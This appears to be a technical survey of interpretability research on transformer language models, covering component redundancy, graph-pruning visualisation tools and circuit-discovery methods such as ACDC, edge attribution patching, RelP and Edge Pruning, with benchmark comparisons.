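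### Why training produces redundancy

GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training so that the model can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Wang and colleagues suspected that this is why other components compensate when one is removed. But Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout, also compensates in this way (the Hydra effect), so dropout can't be the only cause.

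Dropout during training may add to redundancy. *Scheduled DropHead* (2020) reports that randomly dropping whole heads during training made models more robust to head pruning. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained versions of BERT with and without ordinary dropout, then tried to change the facts the models had learned. One editing method worked better on the models trained without dropout, while another showed no difference. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that dropout leads a model to store several copies of a fact, but they did not look for the copies, so the editing results are only indirect evidence.

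A better-supported explanation is that extra heads speed up learning. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer transformer, without dropout, to label an image by finding the matching image earlier in its input. Several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads, which find an earlier match to the current item and copy what followed it. After training, the model reached about 98% accuracy using only the strongest second-layer head, and about the same using only the other seven.

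Singh and colleagues then repeated the training with only one second-layer head active, trying each of the eight in turn. Each head could learn the task alone, but the model learned more slowly than with all eight. This is direct evidence that redundant heads can help during training, as Voita and colleagues' results with a pruned translation model had suggested. However, the experiment used a tiny model with no MLP blocks, and it doesn't explain why the extra heads remain after training, although ordinary training doesn't specifically penalise keeping them.

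Rushing and Nanda discuss a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction and each layer reduces the remaining error. If a name mover is removed, the name hasn't yet been copied, so a later head that can copy it does. In support, they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, and the backups began copying the name. On ordinary text, backups sometimes copy names even when no head has been removed. But Rushing and Nanda observed informally that the model doesn't seem to compensate for the removal of induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token, so the hypothesis probably doesn't cover every head.

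Components that cancel others need a different explanation. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot, favouring the right name too strongly in the middle layers, and that copy suppression develops to correct this. The logit lens showed that the right name's lead peaked before the output in the four smaller Pythia models and at the output in the two largest. Overshoot and suppression also broadly rose and fell together during training in the four models they tracked. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not test whether changing one affected the other.

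*The Hydra Effect* also conjectures that training occasionally breaks components and so rewards models that can work without them. The paper did not test this.

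## Pruning by activation, attention score and vector size

Ablation takes a separate run for each component, and other components can compensate for the ablated one, hiding how much it mattered. A faster approach is to run the model once, without ablating anything, and keep only the components with the largest activations, attention scores or vectors. This works only if size is a good guide to importance.

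Katz and Belinkov judged the full graph unreadable, so their visualisation tool, VISIT, leaves out many components. They argue that these are redundant and don't affect the model's intermediate results.

### How VISIT prunes the graph

VISIT draws the forward pass at the last token position, along with the keys and values that the heads take from earlier positions. It ranks multiplication edges by their coefficients and edges into a sum by the norm (length) of the added vector.

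In the attention block, VISIT keeps every head's query and output, but only the keys and values with the highest attention scores. The heads' outputs form one long vector, and each entry multiplies one row of the output matrix. VISIT keeps the entries with the largest absolute values. In the MLP block, it keeps the neurons with the largest absolute activations. It then deletes any node that has no edges left. The user can change the number of neurons shown and restrict the graph to a few layers.

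VISIT labels each remaining node with its top logit-lens token and colours it by how highly it ranks the model's final answer. It draws higher-scoring edges thicker. On the prompt "Buenos Aires is the capital of", the probability of "Argentina" rises from below 1% to about 63% in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. A reader can follow the thickest edge back to head 11, whose top token is "Argentina", and from there to the value with the highest attention score. That value came from the token "Aires" and has "Argentina" among its top four tokens.

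The model multiplies each coefficient by a vector, so the coefficient alone doesn't determine the size of the contribution. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 1, while another has an activation of 1 and an output vector of length 3. The second adds the longer vector to the residual stream, but VISIT ranks the first higher. Attention scores have the same problem. When a head uses the first token as an attention sink, that token gets the highest score, so VISIT would keep that edge even though the edge carries almost no information about the prompt.

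### What shared vocabulary shows

To justify the pruning, Katz and Belinkov compared vectors from different points in the attention calculation. They took 100 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements such as "The capital of Norway is", and used only prompts that GPT-2 medium completed correctly (it gets about 8% of the dataset right). They applied the logit lens to each vector, took its 50 highest-ranked tokens, and measured the overlap:

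overlap = number of tokens in both top-50 lists / 50

Two vectors that share 20 of their top tokens have an overlap of 0.4. Two random vectors had an average overlap of about 0.002.

When the researchers ranked the heads in each layer by the norm of their output, only the few largest heads noticeably overlapped with the attention block's output. Within each head, only the one to three values with the highest attention scores overlapped with the head's output. The largest heads differed from prompt to prompt, so the pruning has to be redone for each prompt. The results were similar in GPT-2 XL, and when they included prompts the model got wrong.

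The number of values falls only modestly because the longest prompt had 14 tokens. The experiment also tested only the attention block, although most of the nodes that VISIT removes are MLP neurons. For those neurons, Katz and Belinkov rely on earlier research and on the graphs they inspected.

Even within the attention block, the overlap isn't causal evidence. A large vector usually resembles a sum it dominates, whether or not the rest of the model uses it. Suppose two heads output (10, 0) and (0, 1), which add to (10, 1). The first head's output is much closer to the total, but if the next layer uses only the second entry, only the second head matters. Finding this out would require changing each head's output and observing the effect.

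Top-50 lists also don't show suppression. On the Mary-and-John prompt, VISIT shows that a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small gives "Mary" the lowest possible rank. Wang and colleagues had already found that this head and others lower the logit of the correct name. Katz and Belinkov take such matches as support for their approach, but don't claim it can replace the original experiments. VISIT draws every head, though, so the match supports its token labels more than its pruning rule.

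They also acknowledge that the less active neurons may help to build the prediction, in which case a graph without them could be misleading. Suppose VISIT shows ten neurons in a layer of GPT-2 small, and each adds 2 to a logit, for a total of 20. If each of the other 3,062 neurons adds 0.01, the hidden neurons add about 31 in total.

### Large activations that say little about the prompt

Another problem with ranking neurons by activation is that some neurons are among the most active on almost every prompt. Katz and Belinkov noticed these neurons in VISIT's graphs and call them regularization neurons. In each of the last six layers of GPT-2 medium, at least one of the 4,096 neurons was among the 100 most active on more than 85% of the prompts.

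The output vectors of these neurons are unusually long, but the logit lens turns them into fairly even distributions over the vocabulary, so they probably don't favour any particular answer strongly. In each of these layers, the top tokens of at least one such neuron are function words, which were never the right answer in this experiment. Katz and Belinkov suggest that the neurons act as a regulariser or as a constant offset to the residual stream. VISIT helps readers spot these neurons by drawing edges into sums in a paler grey when the vector's token distribution is more even.

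Other researchers have found neurons with similar properties. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 medium model that has the 15th-largest norm in the model but only a tiny effect on the logits. When this neuron is more active, it lengthens the residual stream, and the final layer norm then shrinks everything else in it. The model becomes less confident, but its ranking of tokens hardly changes. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) uses these two properties, a large norm and a small effect on the logits, to search for more such neurons. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), ablating three of them in GPT-2 medium changed how evenly the model spread its probabilities but had little effect on which tokens it predicted. These may not be the neurons that Katz and Belinkov found.

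Some large activations, like the huge, nearly constant values that Sun and colleagues described, are essential to the model without being specific to the prompt. When Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues set six of the largest activations in Pythia-160M to zero, accuracy fell from 41% to 21% (*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, 2026). Zeroing six random activations lowered it by less than one percentage point.

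To keep these neurons from crowding out others, one could rank neurons by how far their activation is from its average over many prompts. A neuron that is always highly active would then score low, unless its activation was unusual on the prompt being analyzed.

### Information Flow Routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, also prune the graph after a single forward pass. Their graph has two nodes per layer at every token position, one for the residual stream after the attention block and one for it after the MLP block. Each node is a sum of vectors, and each vector is an edge. They instead score each edge by how close its vector is to the sum.

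An attention edge carries what one head copies from one position, which is the value vector passed through the head's output matrix and multiplied by the attention score. The edge therefore reflects the size of the value vector as well as the score. The whole MLP block is a single edge, and another edge carries the residual stream forward.

Let y be a node and z one of the vectors that add up to it. With ‖v‖ for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, the scores are

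proximity of z = ‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, or 0 if this is negative

importance of z = proximity of z / sum of the proximities of all vectors entering y

For example, suppose the vectors (4, 1), (1, 0) and (0, −1) enter a node. Their sum is (5, 0), which has size 5.

| Vector | Distance from (5, 0) | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0) | 4 + 0 = 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 0.25 |
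| (0, −1) | 5 + 1 = 6 | 0, since 5 − 6 is negative | 0 |

The formula gives the third vector no importance, although that vector cancels the 1 in the second entry of the first vector. Without the third vector, the total would be (5, 1). A pruned graph can therefore omit a component that cancels part of another's output, such as an MLP neuron that offsets part of what a head writes.

A vector also scores lower when it overshoots the total. If the total in some entry is 5, a vector with a 5 there gains 5 in proximity, while a vector with a 10 gains nothing from that entry, because 10 is as far from 5 as 0 is. Two large vectors that mostly cancel can therefore both score low, even though together they determine the result.

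The search works backward from the final residual stream vector at the last token position. It scores every edge into that node, keeps those whose importance is above a threshold τ, and repeats the process at the nodes they come from until it reaches the input tokens. Ferrando and Voita used a τ of 0.04 to draw the graph for the Mary-and-John prompt and 0.01 for examples from Llama 2 7B, a 2023 Meta model.

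The importances of the edges into each node add up to one, so the threshold applies to an edge's share of that node, not to its share of the final output. An edge that supplies 5% of a node passes a threshold of 0.04, even if that node supplies only 5% of the next one. At the same threshold, the search would drop 30 edges with an importance of 0.03 each, even though together they make up 90% of a node.

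A single threshold also favors MLP edges over attention edges. MLP edges generally score higher because an MLP block is scored as one large vector, while the attention block is split into many small ones. Ferrando and Voita suggest that one could use separate thresholds, but they didn't try this.

### What the routes found, and how fast

Ferrando and Voita extracted the routes for 50 examples of the Mary-and-John task in 5 seconds, compared with the 8 minutes Conmy and colleagues reported for their patching method. Their method needs no contrasting prompt, so it works on any text. It also removes nothing from the model, so backup components can't distort the scores, but the scores don't show what would happen if a component were removed.

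The routes for the task consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. They also included several heads that were active on nearly every example but were not in the earlier circuit. These general-purpose heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, were also important for sentences with three different names, and they disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for those sentences.

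In Llama 2 7B, a head's importance depended heavily on the type of text. Some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important on ordinary web text, and other heads mattered most for code and for languages other than English. The pruning experiments on OPT-66B had suggested the same.

The routes also showed that the model does very little at the first full stop in a text. Almost every attention and MLP block there, between the first few layers and the last few, had an importance near zero, so that part of the graph was mostly an unchanged residual stream. Later tokens attended to this full stop much as they attend to the special marker at the start of a text, even when it was part of an abbreviation such as "St."

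However, the routes show what each head copied but not why it attended where it did. Ferrando and Voita treat the attention scores as fixed numbers, so the queries and keys that produced them are not in the graph. If an early head affects the answer only by changing where a later head attends, the routes can omit it.

### What later work kept and changed

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) turned the routes into an interactive viewer, tested on models with up to 30 billion parameters. Users can adjust the threshold and click on an edge to see which heads are responsible for it. Clicking on an MLP block shows the neurons that contributed most, whereas VISIT shows the most active ones. The viewer also displays each head's contributions next to its attention scores, because a high score doesn't always mean a large contribution.

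Like VISIT, other tools combine token labels with a drawing of the flow. *InTraVisTo* (2025) shows the logit-lens reading of every layer and position as a heat map, alongside a Sankey diagram in which thicker bands represent larger flows. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) includes the routes among several methods for attributing an output to the input tokens.

In *Attention as a Routing Graph*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) add the causal test that VISIT lacks. They score each attention edge by its attention score times the norm of its value vector and ignore edges to the first token. Starting from the answer position, they keep the 15 highest-scoring incoming edges, move to the positions those edges come from, and repeat for a few steps. They then remove the selected edges from the model and compare the damage with that from removing random sets of the same size.

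On the Mary-and-John task, removing an average of 195 selected edges from GPT-2 small reduced the correct name's lead by 5.30 logits, while removing random edges reduced it by 0.13. The method was less reliable when GPT-2 medium had to continue a repeated pattern. On 19 of 100 prompts, removing the selected edges had no more effect than removing random ones. Manvi and Tajreen point out that the comparison also favours the method, because the selected edges carry far more attention than random edges do. Removing them would probably do more damage even if the method had picked the wrong high-attention edges. Multiplying attention scores by the value norm ranked the edges only slightly better than attention scores alone.

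*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared the routes with methods that estimate causal effects. It used each method to build circuits of many sizes, then replaced everything outside each circuit with its values on a contrasting prompt. The score is the average distance of faithfulness from 1 across circuit sizes, so 0 is best. The table compares the routes with random circuits and one of the best gradient-based methods.

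| Task and model | Random | Routes | Gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Mary and John, Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Mary and John, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The routes did better than random circuits in 8 of the benchmark's 11 combinations of task and model, but they did worse on the Mary-and-John task in the two largest models. The test is somewhat unfair to the routes because they include general-purpose components that behave the same way on both prompts, and keeping those components can't improve the score. The gradient-based method can leave those components out because it uses the contrasting prompt to choose its edges.

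*Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) also found weaknesses in the proximity formula, in a test without contrasting prompts. The paper studied how much of the graph a model needs to reproduce its full distribution over next tokens. It kept the search from output to input, but found that proximity was a poor guide to which edges preserved the distribution, and replaced it with the size of each vector, ‖z‖. In the worked example, the three vectors would score 5, 1 and 1, so the one that cancels part of the first would tie with (1, 0) instead of ranking last.

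They tested 13 models with up to 13 billion parameters on 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia, setting every edge outside the pruned graph to zero. The error fell roughly in a straight line as they kept more edges, so no small set of large edges accounted for most of the prediction. In OLMo2-7B, keeping about 30% of the edges recovered the most likely next token, but not the rest of the distribution. The largest edges still worked better than random ones at every graph size.

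These figures may overstate how many edges the models need. Kervadec and colleagues note that a better search might find smaller graphs, and that replacing the missing edges with their average values instead of zeros might give a more accurate estimate.

The number of edges needed also varied widely between passages. Predicting rare words generally required more edges, and passages that needed many edges in one model tended to need many in others (average rank correlation 0.48). A threshold that suits one prompt may therefore remove too much on another, as an activation cutoff can.

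## Pruning by ablation, gradients and learned masks

The size of a component's output doesn't show what later components do with it. Researchers can find out by removing edges one at a time and seeing how the prediction changes, which takes one run of the model per edge. Gradients can estimate all of these changes from a few runs. Researchers can also train a switch for each edge or node and keep the edges or nodes whose switches stay on after training.

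Most of these methods use pairs of prompts, as in activation patching. To remove an edge, they give the later component the earlier component's output on the contrasting prompt, while every other component still receives the normal output.

### Testing one edge at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the method that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, works backward from the output:

1. Start with the full graph and go through the nodes in order, from the output to the input.
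2. At each node, remove one incoming edge and run the model on a set of prompts.
3. Compare the predictions with the full model's. If removing the edge increased the divergence between them by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node.

ACDC tests each edge once, so GPT-2 small needs about 32,000 runs over the set of prompts. (Haider and colleagues describe the cost as quadratic in the number of edges, but the published algorithm has no such repetition.)

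The best-known test uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small usually completes with a later year. With τ at 0.01585 and the model's preference for valid years as the score instead of the divergence, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they included all five of its component types. A graph with 68 edges is small enough for people to trace paths through it. The agreement is a little less impressive because Conmy and colleagues' version of the manual circuit has 262 edges. That version joins every component in one group to every component in the next, so an unnecessary edge between the right groups would also have counted as correct.

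The result depends heavily on the threshold. On the Mary-and-John task, a τ of 0.0575 left nine of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had found and no others. It removed all the heads that lower the correct name's logit. Lowering τ to 0.00398 brought some of those back, but the graph then had 443 edges and included several heads that the manual study had not listed. The threshold limits the damage from each deletion, not the total. With a τ of 0.01, a hundred deletions that each add 0.009 to the divergence would increase it by 0.9.

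ACDC tests each edge with its earlier deletions still in place, so when two edges are interchangeable, the testing order determines which one it keeps. The order changed the result in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments.

ACDC was also tested on two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. It recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced values with zeros, but did poorly when it used values from contrasting inputs. On a task where a small model completes Python documentation, zeros gave far worse circuits than values from contrasting inputs.

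### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching replaces the thousands of tests with one calculation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score the edge from component u to component v as

score = (u's output on the contrasting prompt − u's output on the normal prompt) · ∂loss/∂(input of v)

Like Michel and colleagues' importance score for heads, this estimate extrapolates linearly from the current slope of the loss, but to the contrasting value instead of zero. All the edges into v share the same gradient, and a single backward pass computes the gradients for every node. For each pair of prompts, the method therefore needs two forward passes (one per prompt) and one backward pass, however many edges the model has. It then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

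Syed and colleagues compared the resulting circuits with ones found by hand on three tasks, and judged them better than ACDC's overall. But the scores were poor estimates of the effects measured by activation patching, explaining only 27% of the variation in them on the Python documentation task. For the edges with the largest errors, the effect levelled off as the researchers moved the edge's value gradually towards the contrasting one, so a straight-line estimate from the starting point was too large.

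A method can estimate effects badly and still pick mostly the right edges, since it only has to rank the important ones above the rest. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the manual circuits are also an imperfect standard. After pruning with attribution, they ran ACDC on the remaining edges, which brought the circuit closer to the manual one, and they recommend using the two methods in that order.

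### Where a single gradient goes wrong

Suppose a component has the value x, and a later step computes min(x, 1), which rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. If x is 2 on the normal prompt and 0 on the contrasting one, the two outputs are 1 and 0, so the true effect has a size of 1. A gradient-based estimate multiplies the distance between the two values, which is 2, by the slope:

| Where the slope comes from | Slope | Estimated effect |
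|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt, x = 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrasting prompt, x = 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average over the path from 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Edge attribution patching takes the slope at the normal prompt, so it would score this component as irrelevant. Averaging the slope along the path gives the right answer, because the slopes along a path add up to the total change. Researchers had already used this technique, called integrated gradients, to measure the importance of input words.

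Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied it to edges. They blend the token vectors of the two prompts in several proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients. Five blends were enough in practice, so the method takes about five times as much computation as a single gradient. In the example above, the slopes at five evenly spaced points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2) are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives an estimate of 0.8.

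The estimate would not be exact even with unlimited steps, because the example assumes that every internal value moves along a straight line, and blending the inputs evenly doesn't make that happen. Marks and colleagues' version blends the internal activations instead. It is slower, because the computation it needs grows with the number of layers, and Hanna and colleagues found that it performed about as well as their own method of blending the inputs.

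Averaging also lets researchers use the divergence from the full model's predictions as the loss, because the gradient of that divergence is not zero on the blended inputs. On the unchanged model, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and a single gradient taken there would give every edge a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small. When the model had to name the country of a given capital, averaging raised faithfulness by at least 0.2 at every circuit size. The single gradient failed most on subject-verb agreement, where its circuits had no faithfulness until they reached 1,000 edges. This was partly because it gave a low score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which the other methods ranked highly. Many of the heads it kept had no incoming edges, so the procedure deleted them too, and the circuits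 of 100 and 200 edges ended up empty.

On the Mary-and-John task, averaging didn't help. When the score was the difference between the two names' logits, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from actual activation patching quickly passed 0.8.

### Freezing the nonlinearities

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, avoid the extra passes by changing the backward pass. RelP, short for relevance patching, uses the same formula as edge attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining neural networks. During the backward pass, it treats some quantities as constants:

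- in layer norm, the rescaling factor
- in attention, the attention weights
- in an MLP's nonlinearity, the ratio of the output to the input

Each of these steps then becomes a multiplication by a fixed number, so it is exactly linear. In the min(x, 1) example, the ratio at x = 2 is 1/2. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an effect of 1, using only the normal prompt's slope. This effect is correct because the contrasting value is 0. If the contrasting value were 1, the true effect would be 0, but the formula would give 0.5.

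Gated MLP blocks need another rule because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. If the quantities are 3 and 4, an ordinary gradient calculation assigns the full product, 12, to each, for a total of 24. RelP halves both amounts so that the total is 12.

RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, like edge attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of Mary-and-John prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 using ordinary gradients and 0.956 using RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. In a separate test of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients and took less computation to find. Arora and colleagues use RelP to find circuits made of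 individual neurons.

RelP holds the attention weights fixed, so it passes no credit back through the queries and keys. It can therefore miss a component whose only effect is to change where a later head attends, as can Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes.

### Learning which edges to keep

All the gradient methods score each edge as if it were the only one to be removed, although a circuit leaves out thousands of edges at once. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, chooses the edges together. It keeps the model's weights fixed and gives each edge a mask z between 0 and 1. The input to component v is then

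sum over earlier components u of [ z × (u's current output) + (1 − z) × (u's output on the contrasting prompt) ]

with a separate z for each edge. Training adjusts the masks to keep the predictions close to the full model's while pushing the number of edges down towards a target. The masks are random gates of the kind that Voita and colleagues used to prune translation heads, so most of them finish near 0 or 1, and rounding them gives the circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues also had to add a mask for each node, because training on edges alone had trouble reaching very small circuits.

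The method uses a lot of memory because it has to store every earlier output separately. In an ordinary run, later components all read the same running total, but here each one needs its own mixture of normal and contrasting values.

On a version of the Mary-and-John task with 30 sentence patterns, Edge Pruning found a circuit as faithful as the next-best method's with 2.65 times fewer edges. On simpler tasks, its advantage appeared mainly in very small circuits. It also recovered the correct circuits of two compiled transformers. Bhaskar and colleagues then applied it to CodeLlama-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter model, which has 3.88 million edges at this level of detail. The model had to evaluate logical expressions, given either an instruction or a few worked examples. In each case, about 1,500 edges, or 0.04% of the total, were enough to match the full model's performance. The larger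 circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, and each worked fairly well on the other's prompts.

A search that can combine components freely might also assemble a circuit that the model doesn't normally use. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by running several methods on models with scrambled weights, which should contain no circuit. An earlier method that learns one mask per node still found subgraphs that scored well when it replaced values with zeros, and to some extent when it used contrasting values. Haider and colleagues argue that contrasting values make these false circuits less likely because they push the model towards a wrong answer, so a circuit must include components that distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

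### Removing blocks, heads and neurons together

Edge Pruning treats each MLP block as a single node, so it can't show which neurons matter. Haider and colleagues' method, published in December 2025, puts masks on nodes at several levels: attention and MLP blocks, heads, and individual neurons. GPT-2 small needs only 55,465 of these masks, compared with hundreds of millions if every pair of neurons had one. The method trains all the masks together, with a penalty at each level for keeping nodes. If a block's mask ends at zero, the method removes everything inside the block.

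On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, node pruning removed half the MLP blocks, 76% of the heads and 74% of the MLP neurons, and the remaining circuit still ranked the right name above the other on 96% of prompts. On the greater-than task, it removed 94% of the heads and 91% of the neurons. Edge Pruning removed fewer heads and no MLP blocks on either task, but its predictions stayed closer to the full model's. On the Mary-and-John task, its divergence from the full model was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for node pruning.

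The method also ran on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40-gigabyte GPU. The table gives the share of components it removed from two Llama models. In the pronoun task, the model has to complete sentences such as "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he".

| Task and model | Attention blocks | Attention heads | MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, Llama 3.2 1B | 43.8% | 88.7% | 25.0% |
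| Mary and John, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% | 91.0% | 28.1% |
| Pronouns, Llama 3.2 1B | 62.5% | 93.8% | 37.5% |
| Pronouns, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 94.5% | 40.6% |

On the pronoun task, the method also removed about 81% of the MLP neurons from both models. Haider and colleagues suggest that the higher shares pruned from the larger model reflect greater redundancy, but that model may instead have more components that have nothing to do with choosing a pronoun. A pruned head still supplies its value from the contrasting prompt, and much of what it does, such as keeping track of grammar, may be the same on both prompts, so these figures don't mean that Llama can work with 5% of its heads.

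The pruned graphs are also still too large to read neuron by neuron. The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small contains 3,366 MLP neurons, and the pronoun circuit in Llama 3.1 8B contains roughly 88,000.

In Llama 3.2 1B, five training runs with different random starting points selected largely the same heads for the Mary-and-John task. The circuit the researchers examined kept 58 of the 512 heads. Some of those in the last layers copied the right name or suppressed the wrong one, much as in GPT-2.

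Haider and colleagues also measured the cost of each method on GPT-2 small:

| Method | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 21 seconds | 73 GB |
| Multi-granular node pruning | 350 seconds | 6 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 seconds | 33 GB |

The memory figure for edge attribution patching is misleadingly high because the researchers loaded the whole dataset at once, and smaller batches would need less. The learned masks take longer because they require thousands of training steps, each with forward and backward passes. Node pruning runs for 500 epochs on 150 to 200 examples in batches of 32, which takes roughly 2,500 to 3,500 steps.

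### Pruning first and testing afterwards

The fast methods are less accurate and the accurate ones are slow, so one compromise is to discard the least promising components with a fast method and test only the rest with an accurate one. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) does this with edges. Its method, HAP, first runs edge attribution patching with a low cutoff, which deletes only the lowest-scoring edges. It then runs Edge Pruning on the remaining edges, using the attribution scores to set the initial masks.

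They tested it on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, with all circuits leaving out about 94% of the edges:

| Method | Time | Logit difference | Divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 4 seconds | 3.13 | not reported |
| Edge Pruning | 2,921 seconds | 3.48 | 0.190 |
| HAP | 1,579 seconds | 3.42 | 0.188 |

HAP took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and produced a circuit of about the same quality. It also kept four heads, called S-inhibition heads, that stop the name movers from copying "John". Edge attribution patching left some of them out when it was used alone to produce a small circuit. Gu and colleagues explain that these heads work together, so each one scores low even though the group is essential. A low initial cutoff keeps them for the second stage, which can evaluate them as a group. The evidence covers only one task and one small model,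 and the researchers haven't yet worked out how to set the cutoff.

*Accelerated Path Patching* (APP; Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to heads. It aims to speed up path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component sends to another along a specific route. Path patching starts with the heads that affect the output directly, then looks for earlier heads that affect those, and so on, with a new run for each candidate. To reduce the number of candidates, APP first uses FLAP, a pruning method designed to make models smaller. FLAP scores heads by the size of their weights and how their activations behave, so it needs only a few runs.

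FLAP is a poor substitute for path patching. To match the performance of path patching's circuits in GPT-2 small, it had to keep many more heads, including 87 instead of 5 on the pronoun task. It also tended to discard heads that respond only to particular content. These heads may look unimportant in general but be crucial to the task.

The researchers therefore wrote a contrastive version, which scores a head by how much its activations differ between the normal and contrasting prompts:

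score = |weight| × ‖normal activations − contrasting activations‖

This reduced the pronoun circuit to 38 heads. However, the contrastive score discards heads that the task needs if they behave the same on both prompts. The original FLAP would keep some of these. Accelerated Path Patching keeps the heads that either version selects, which removes 56% of the candidates on average, and then runs path patching on the heads it kept.

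Across four models and five tasks, this reduced the computation by 59.63% to 93.27%. The circuits restored an average of 70.42% of the model's preference for the right answer, compared with 76.00% for ordinary path patching. If the first stage removes a head that matters, path patching can't recover it. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Large, the accelerated method found fewer than half of the heads in the original circuit, and performance fell from 93% to 68%. These experiments also left out the MLP blocks.

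### Results on a common benchmark

Most of these comparisons come from the developers of one of the methods, who chose the tasks and settings. MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, scores methods on the same prompts and models, and keeps some prompts hidden. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports an open competition on this benchmark, in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits.

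For each method, the table gives the average distance from a faithfulness of 1 over nine circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that keep between 0.1% and 50% of the edges. A distance of 0 is best. The last two columns show integrated gradients with blended inputs and with blended activations.

| Task | Random circuits | Single gradient | Blended inputs | Blended activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
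| Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, answer given in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| School science, easy | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| School science, hard | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

All three methods do very well on the two simplest tasks. On the harder ones, averaging the gradient gives no improvement, and blending the activations is clearly worse on the science questions. Averaging helps more in some smaller models, such as Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where it reduces the distance on the Mary-and-John task from 0.15 to 0.02 or less.

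In January 2026, Arora and colleagues tested RelP, a later method, on the same five Llama tasks. They compared it with the methods in Mueller and colleagues' original paper, but not with the competition entries. RelP had the lowest distance on three tasks and the second lowest on the other two.

Among those entries, Nikankin and colleagues improved how edges are chosen after scoring. They recalculated the scores on different samples of prompts and dropped edges whose effect changed sign, since these help on some samples and hurt on others. Their circuits were among the best on the Mary-and-John task in every model, but their distance on Llama's multiple-choice task was 0.45, far worse than the 0.09 from a single gradient. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of several methods, including an Edge Pruning run that started from gradient scores, much as HAP does. This gave the lowest distance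 on Qwen's multiple-choice task, 0.04, but they reported results only for the two smallest models. The competition's results don't include ACDC or multi-granular node pruning.

The benchmark's second score is average faithfulness, which rewards circuits for outperforming the model. Mondorf and colleagues' combined method scored 2.43 on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, so on average its circuits preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did. Arad and colleagues consider this score useful for finding components that help with a task, and faithfulness's distance from 1 more useful for explaining what the model does. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that the distance penalises methods for correctly finding components that push against the right answer, because including them lowers the circuit's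 faithfulness.

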